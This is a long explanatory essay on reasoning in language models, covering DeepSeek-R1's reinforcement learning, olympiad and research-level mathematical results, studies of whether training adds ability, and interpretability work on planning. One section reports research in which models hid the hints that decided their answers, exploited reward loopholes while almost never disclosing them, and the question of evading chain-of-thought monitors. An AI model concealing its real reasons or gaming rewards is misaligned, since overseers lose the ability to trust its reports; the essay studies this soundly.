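Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. They first used reinforcement learning alone to train a version called R1-Zero. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic, 16 times each. It picked its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differed. A simple program marked every attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate labelled parts, but the reasoning itself was not marked.

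The training procedure compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If an attempt earns the reward *r*, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Take a group of eight attempts, two of them correct, and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If all eight attempts also earned the reward for layout, the advantages would be the same, because the mean would rise by the same amount as every score.

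The procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much the model can gain from changing the probability of any one attempt, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, so that a few lucky attempts cannot change it too much. An older method trains a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average instead, which requires far less computing.

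The size of the adjustment depends on how hard the question is for the model at that moment.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on what the model learns. If all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about which was better. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge on difficult questions, and notes that one later method drops the questions on which no attempt succeeds. The model can only learn from problems it already solves sometimes, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether the training adds an ability or brings out one the base model already had.

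Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer out of 16 raised it to 86.7 per cent. The solutions also grew much longer, although nobody had asked for that. The model began to check its work, try a second approach when the first stalled, and go back over earlier steps. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its solutions. The model had no human-written example solutions that did these things at this stage, but the base model had seen plenty of worked mathematics during pretraining, including, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

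R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, further rounds of reinforcement learning, and training on ordinary requests. The first addition cut the AIME score to 59.0 per cent, and later stages brought it back to 79.8. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records that other teams soon used the same kind of reward on much smaller models, including one with 3 billion weights trained on 50,000 questions, so the method did not depend on a DeepSeek secret.

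### From answers to proofs

An AIME answer is one number, so a model that guesses the right number or reaches it through a flawed argument gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly. The 2024 problems had also been public for most of a year before DeepSeek released its base model. A new contest that requires full proofs avoids both difficulties, and in March 2025 researchers tested models on one.

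In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to the leading reasoning-trained models within hours of the contest, before solutions could have reached any training data. People with olympiad experience marked the proofs as they would mark a student's. DeepSeek-R1, o1-pro and most of the others earned less than 5 per cent of the points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out around the time of the test, earned about a quarter. The models skipped essential steps as obvious, or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would continue, and they nearly always presented the result as a finished proof. When models marked the proofs instead, their marks were far too high.

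This was good evidence for the sceptics. A student who could get 80 per cent on the AIME would normally make some progress on an olympiad proof, so the models' scores on answers had overstated their reasoning. The training also makes this result unsurprising, because the program that assigned the reward checked only the final answer and gave the model no feedback on whether the steps before it were valid.

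Four months later, two companies reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. An experimental model from OpenAI and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved the first five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 reached that score. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips for olympiad questions.

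Both were research systems that used far more computation than the models in the March test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly any one model improved. It does show that the weakness with proofs was not built into the design. Olympiad problems are still unusual, because the people who set them know that each has a solution a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two.

### New mathematics in 2026

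The next test, First Proof, used research problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist first said that an internal model had probably solved six, then lowered this to at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the number was uncertain because the proofs were long arguments in specialised fields, which only experts could check.

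These ten problems had solutions that their authors were keeping private. From May onwards, models were solving problems that nobody had solved. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946, which is how many pairs of *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another problem that had stood for decades. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, and the model's share of the work on them is fairly clear. The model found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost a customer roughly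 $2,000. People turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

Credit was harder to assign in September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American, the proof shows that the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge had been using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, the proof depended partly on a human idea about where to look, although he and Alpöge had been using several companies' models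 themselves.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. People had chosen about 4,000 problems, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's article *New Math from OpenAI*, the model received most of them as a single prompt each. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the typical effort at about three hours of the computation OpenAI's most expensive chatbot uses for thinking. Models had much more human guidance in every earlier case. If each group stands for about one problem, the model produced nothing worth publishing on more than 90 per cent of the problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that only about 45 per cent of the papers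 came with proofs a computer could check. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regarded as their most important open problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the number a simple formula predicts.

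Alpöge took an active part in the work, on a problem he had planned since his student days to tackle one day. According to his account, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then began to supply steps that astonished him. For example, it suggested that a chain of constructions on which the argument depends should have length about √X when the sum being estimated has length X. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. The work took about six weeks and began with an idea that OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

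An earlier attempt gives some sense of how much the steering helped. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not, but it produced a smaller new result about the same function and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The two attempts may also have differed in the model and the time spent, so the comparison is not clean. Still, nobody has shown that a model could have found the full proof from a single request, and Alpöge used a model to find it.

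Nobody had to trust either of them that the proof was correct, because it was 17 million lines of Lean, which a computer can check. There was no paper in English. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof. The maintainers confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, the code runs without errors, the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accept every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

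People are taking longer to understand the proof. For a short time at least, no one could explain all of it, although it was certainly correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three companies' models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. A shorter version of the Lean proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

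### What the results do to the forecast and the denial

Hinton's five-year forecast has almost two years left, and it has already done better than most people's more precise forecasts. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of people with strong forecasting records had put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

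Whether models already reason better than people depends on which people and what counts as reasoning. The best models now prove mathematical results that no mathematician had managed to prove, and by that standard they reason better than nearly everyone. It is less clear that they reason better than a leading mathematician working with one of them. The two most recent results are mixed evidence on this, since the October manuscripts needed little from people beyond a list of problems, while the November proof needed an expert who knew where to look.

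The record is thinner outside mathematics and programming, probably because the training needs a reliable marker for answers. Guo and colleagues said that such a marker is hard to build for tasks like writing, and that a model marked by another model tends to find ways to score well without doing the task. They therefore used reinforcement learning on such tasks only briefly for R1. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on "anything you can definitely test", which in his view includes building better AI. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because there is no definite test of a wedding plan. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 300 papers and similarly describes reasoning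 in language models as a family of behaviours that depend heavily on the task and how people test it. The five-year forecast came true early for problems whose solutions a machine can check, but remains open for the rest.

The claim that this kind of system could never reason has held up less well. LeCun's version was a calculation that long answers are bound to go wrong, which assumed that a model can't recover from a mistake. On that assumption, a model that solved 78 per cent of AIME problems with 5,000-token solutions would need an error rate of about one token in 20,000. But R1-Zero's solutions contain false starts that the model then abandons, so the assumption is wrong. R1 learned to correct itself within its own text, with no tools, not even a calculator. In the Lean proofs of 2026, by contrast, an outside checker rejected bad steps.

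Part of LeCun's position has held up. He doubted that learning from text would be enough, and the improvement from GPT-4 to these models came from rewarding correct answers as well as from training on more text. But he also blamed the models' design, which generates text one token at a time, and the models of 2026 still work that way.

Chomsky and his co-authors had argued that a language model cannot rule things out. A proof does this, and the Riemann proof rules out every exception to a rule about infinitely many numbers. A defender of their essay could answer that they were asking for explanation, and that the first version of the Riemann proof explains nothing because no one can follow its 17 million lines. That is fair, but the objection is weaker against the olympiad proofs of 2025, each a few pages of English that experienced markers could follow and accept.

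### Are the written steps the real reasoning?

When solving a problem, a model trained to reason writes a long text that reads like someone thinking. Training doesn't guarantee that this text records how the model reached its answer, though people tend to read it that way. The reward depends on the answer and the format, so a model loses no reward if it bases its answer on one consideration and writes about another.

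In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and others were dubious, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written steps mentioned it.

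Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. With the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Solutions that left the hint out were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the cause. The models often wrote elaborate arguments for the hinted answer, which was sometimes wrong, as though they had reached it by working through the question.

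A second experiment more closely resembled how companies train models. Each training task had a loophole that let models earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99 per cent of cases, and in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. At first, further training on difficult problems made models disclose hints more often, but the disclosure rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on the other.

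These results show that a model's written steps can leave out what decided its answer, but not that the steps are useless. Using a hint that the answer is A requires no working out, so a model can do it in the fixed amount of computation it has for a single token. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), where they distinguished steps that a model writes to justify an answer it already has from steps it needs to reach one. In their experiments, when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing, the model had to put the relevant reasoning in its text, where a reader could find it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported much the same that summer. When it replaced the simple hints with clues that took real work to decode, the models almost always showed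 that they were using them.

DeepSeek's training run fits this reply. Solutions got longer as scores rose, and both jumped at step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum solution length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A model that already had its answers would gain little from a higher limit. Part of the jump may come from solutions that the old limit had cut off, but if a solution needs the extra length, its steps are helping to produce the answer.

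How far a reader can trust the steps therefore depends on the problem. When a model can answer a question at once, its chain of thought is poor evidence of why it gave that answer. On a competition problem, the chain of thought contains at least part of the actual calculation, though the model need not write it in a form people can follow. When Guo and colleagues rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, the text became easier to follow, but the model became slightly worse at solving the problems.

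## Did that training add reasoning or bring out what was already there?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally, so a higher score may mean that the training taught the model to reason, or only that the model now does more often what it could already do after pretraining. The difference matters for the 2023 claims because GPT-4 came out eighteen months before o1, and Hinton's case for GPT-4 rested on what learning to predict text had produced. If pretraining had already built most of the reasoning that o1 and R1 later showed, he was closer to right about GPT-4 than its scores suggested, but if the later training built it, the sceptics described GPT-4 well.

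### Giving a model many attempts

Researchers look for hidden ability by letting a model try each problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will usually appear unable to solve it on a single attempt, but in 100 attempts it has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A model that can never solve the problem will still fail on all 100.

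Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In one experiment, they used DeepSeek's method to train the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 others.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
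|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training nearly tripled the score on one attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. But on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, the model was still slightly ahead of its base after 150 steps of training, solving 97.2 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts against 96.2 per cent. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no new kinds of reasoning. The test can detect added reasoning, since a Qwen model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base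 model at every number of attempts.

Guessing is a serious problem for this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would be right about once in a thousand tries. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the most that Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME, it would solve about 64 per cent of the problems, or 19 out of 30. To guard against this, they removed problems a model could guess without working and read the solutions to the hardest ones themselves. The base model had solved seven of these, and five of the six they could judge had at least one valid solution. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program will hardly ever pass every test by accident.

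People can miss errors even when they read the solutions. Yue and colleagues printed two solutions as examples of correct reasoning by the base model. One is for a problem about a town whose residents own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy hearts, which asks how many own all four. The model uses the right equation and gets the right answer, 73, but only because two addition errors cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905.

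Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They used a second language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A lenient judge would probably have helped the base model more, since more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning.

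Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning steps. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent, and that the model reasons soundly in 30 per cent of its attempts. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The average advantage is then (0.9 − 0.41)/0.49, or +1.0, for sound attempts and (0.2 − 0.41)/0.49, or −0.43, for flawed ones. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody grades the steps, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

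### One problem, or random marks

If reinforcement learning taught mathematics, training on many problems should work much better than training on one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems gave nearly the same results, 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

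Many other single problems worked almost as well. One was to find how fast the wind must blow to exert 32 pounds of pressure on a sail. Before any training, the model gave the accurate answer, 12.7, in 58 per cent of its attempts, and the answer in the training data, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned algebra from this problem.

But the starting score of 36 per cent was misleadingly low. In one printed example, the untrained model copies out the question, repeats the word "Highlight" and never gives an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain, whether from training on one problem or a thousand, to the model learning to answer in the proper form. When they changed the answer to the sail problem to 929,725, so that the model almost never earned a reward, the score still rose to 64.4 per cent. A part of the training procedure that encourages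 varied output raised it to 63.4 per cent without any reward. Training on the sail problem raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions, by only 5 points, from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, against 29.1 with correct rewards. They traced the gain from random rewards to the cap on how much the training can change the probability of an attempt, which in practice favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write its solutions as code, without running it, and did better when it did. Random rewards raised the share of solutions written as code from 65 to over 90 per cent. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a tendency of this kind, often gained nothing.

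The gains may instead come from contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. On a test newer than the model, it completed none. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which solved the candy-heart problem, completed 4 of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, so memory may have helped there too. To rule out memorization, they generated long arithmetic expressions at random. On these, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and the trained Qwen model did better than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. This is evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the effects of training, and that training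 does more than bring out what 16 attempts would have found anyway.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to test what a model had already learned in pretraining. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from the model and the question. They took copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early copies improved little even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but hardly with random ones. Some copies saved after the developers switched to a selected mixture of text, which included more material for specific tasks, made large gains with random rewards as well. Because the problems were new, contamination cannot explain all of these gains.

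Mao and colleagues also found two copies that both scored 3.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5 per cent for one copy and 55 per cent for the other. The ability the second copy had acquired in pretraining did not appear in its initial score. The best runs exaggerate the effect of random rewards, though. When the group trained a late copy with random rewards, its best run went from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points.

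### Getting more from an untrained model

Training may not be necessary if the problem is only that a base model picks its words badly. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed how a base model chooses its text without changing its weights. The usual way to make a model less random is to favour the most likely token at each step, but this can steer it away from the most likely whole text. Suppose a model can write only three texts, "ab" with probability 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. The most likely text is "ab", but the most likely first letter is "b". If a program raises the probability of each letter to the fourth power, the model writes "ab" about 16 per cent of the time. If it raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power instead, the model writes "ab" about 61 per cent of the time.

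Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible texts of several hundred tokens, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the model assigns a higher probability. It does this ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens. The procedure never checks whether an answer is right.

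| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Favouring likely tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Favouring likely whole texts | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it recovers most of the gain that training produced on MATH-500 and beats the trained model at programming. Simply favouring likely tokens recovers two thirds of the MATH-500 gain. Qwen's training data probably included many of these problems, so a method that favours probable text may also favour memorized text.

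In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on harder problems, 120 from the AIME, and found no consistent improvement. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Qwen model, which scored 10.0 per cent before reinforcement learning and 19.3 after. They then had the base model write the text, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and the mixture recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

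Some of those tokens were trivial. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices that no simple rule reproduced. Two rules that failed were inserting words like "Wait" at fixed points and using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement. A base model that can write 96 per cent of a good solution has most of the necessary skills. It lacked the ability to make the right choice at a few points, and those choices affected everything after them, including the length, which nearly doubled.

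### Problems the untrained model never solved

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. Their method, ProRL, trains for much longer on a wider mix of problems. The training penalises the model for departing from an earlier version of itself, and ProRL periodically replaces that version with a newer one. They reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model could not.

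Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including Liu, checked this question by question in *The Invisible Leash*, with thousands of attempts on many of the questions. The starting model had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned from R1's solutions. Of 3,404 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The gains were mostly outside mathematics. On one difficult task, colouring the points of a network so that no linked points match, the earlier ProRL model succeeded on 96 per cent of single attempts and its starting model on 12 per cent, but both solved every case within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring larger networks, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried.

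The 175 losses are probably less serious than they look. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the problems and the earlier ProRL model 83.3 per cent, with 8,192 attempts at each problem. Random guessing would solve almost all of them in that many attempts, so part of the difference may only mean that the trained model's answers vary less. The 48 gains are harder to dismiss, though they are few out of 3,404.

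A model that learns only from success can't learn from a problem it never solves. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on finding paths through networks, and when the base model always failed, no refinement of the training helped. When the researchers added easy cases, the model learned from those and then progressed to the hard ones. They tested only this one task, but it shows that training can take a model beyond the problems it could solve at first. Short training runs do less. In an experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning corrected a small Qwen model's answers to 29 school-level problems, but the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

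### Was GPT-4 better at reasoning than it looked?

The evidence suggests that pretraining gave the small open models most of the skills that competition mathematics requires, and that short reinforcement learning mainly made them use those skills more reliably. A low score on one attempt therefore understated what the models had learned from prediction alone, which supports part of Hinton's claim.

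It supports his claim about GPT-4 much less directly, because none of these studies used GPT-4, and it is far from certain that GPT-4 had the same hidden ability. Qwen2.5 appeared a year and a half later, with strong mathematical training, and web text by then included many solutions written by other models. Such differences can matter a lot. In the OLMo experiments, two copies of one model had the same score but differed greatly in how much training could improve them. GPT-4's failures in 2023 are consistent both with a model that reasoned erratically and with one that couldn't reason.

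If a model finds the right answer once in a hundred attempts, a sceptic can fairly call it luck rather than understanding. When the answer is only a number, this is often true. A valid solution with many steps is better evidence, but it can also be found by chance. Suppose a solution requires ten decisions, each between two reasonable-looking options. A model that can produce both options but picks between them at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the solution on each attempt, and about a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Such a model can produce the right steps but can't reliably choose them over the wrong ones. If understanding a concept means using it correctly in new cases, this is partial understanding at best, and Marcus, who required reasoning to be reliable, would not call it intelligence.

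Reliability also matters more as problems get longer because, as LeCun described, errors compound. If training raises the share of right choices from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of getting ten in a row right rises only from 90 to 99 per cent, but the chance of getting a thousand right rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 37 per cent. Self-correction makes the true figures less extreme, but base models probably couldn't have produced the long proofs of 2026 in any practical number of attempts.

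## Do models plan ahead before they write?

A language model writes one token at a time and cannot go back, which might keep it from knowing how a sentence will end before it gets there. Bubeck and colleagues gave this as the reason GPT-4 did badly on texts whose beginning depends on their end. But Hinton thought GPT-4 could plan, though less well than people. In 2023 both could judge only by what the model wrote. Since then, researchers have looked inside networks for hidden plans, meaning internal preparations for later words that the model doesn't write out.

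The design of language models does not rule out planning ahead. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Researchers call these numbers its activity at that token. Some parts of a layer work on one token at a time, while others, called attention, bring in information from earlier tokens. The activity at a token can therefore depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the next token, but because later predictions draw on the activity at earlier tokens, it also favours early computation that helps with those predictions. A model could in principle choose a rhyming word at the end of one line and use it to end the next.

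### How Anthropic traced a model's computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for hidden steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single unit in its network often responds to several unrelated things, they used a replacement model, introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. This second network imitates the parts of Claude that work on one token at a time. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at once, so each tends to stand for one recognisable concept. Researchers learn what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it. Some features respond to a particular word, and others to something as abstract as a mood or a step in an argument.

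For each prompt, the team then drew an attribution graph, a partial map of how features affected one another and the output. The replacement model never matches Claude exactly, so the graph includes terms for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The graph also takes Claude's attention on that prompt as given, without explaining it. Within those limits, the researchers could calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered each later one. They deleted the weak connections and sorted the remaining features by hand into groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the work at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

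A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team turned a group of features up or down in Claude itself while it processed the prompt, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. Some changes inside the network follow automatically from the intervention, so Claude's output is better evidence than those changes.

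### A hidden step through Texas

When the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continues with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

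When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they turned down the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed much the same, but Claude no longer answered with a capital.

They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they turned down the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced that answer. Replacing Texas with places that are not American states also worked, though some of these replacements needed a stronger intervention.

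On this question, Claude combined two facts while computing a single token, with no chain of thought. That is more than the copying from similar sentences that Marcus described. But the direct connection from Dallas to Austin shows that association also contributed, and Claude often uses several routes at once, as it does when it adds two numbers. The hidden step only helps to produce the next word, so it isn't a plan.

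### A rhyme chosen before the line began

Planning further ahead can help a model write rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude could have written most of that line without planning a rhyme and chosen one only at the last word. Anthropic says the team expected to find this and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

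Researchers found that Claude planned possible rhymes before writing the second line of a poem. At the line break, features for the sound of the first line's last word activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. They promoted features for comparisons, which made Claude more likely to write "like".

When the team turned down the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". When they switched on a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The same change at any other token didn't affect the last word, so the choice took place at the line break.

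To see whether this worked more widely, the researchers planted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the planted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, Claude's line had originally ended in "night", but with "rabbit" planted it wrote of a path lit for "a lone white rabbit". One of the published successes ends in "a timid hare", so either the feature represents the animal as much as the word, or the researchers were lenient in counting successes.

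The 70 per cent is how often Claude followed a plan that the researchers had planted, so it does not measure how often Claude plans unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the word. They said that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes, which they called existence proofs. The experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it, but not how much of its ordinary writing works this way.

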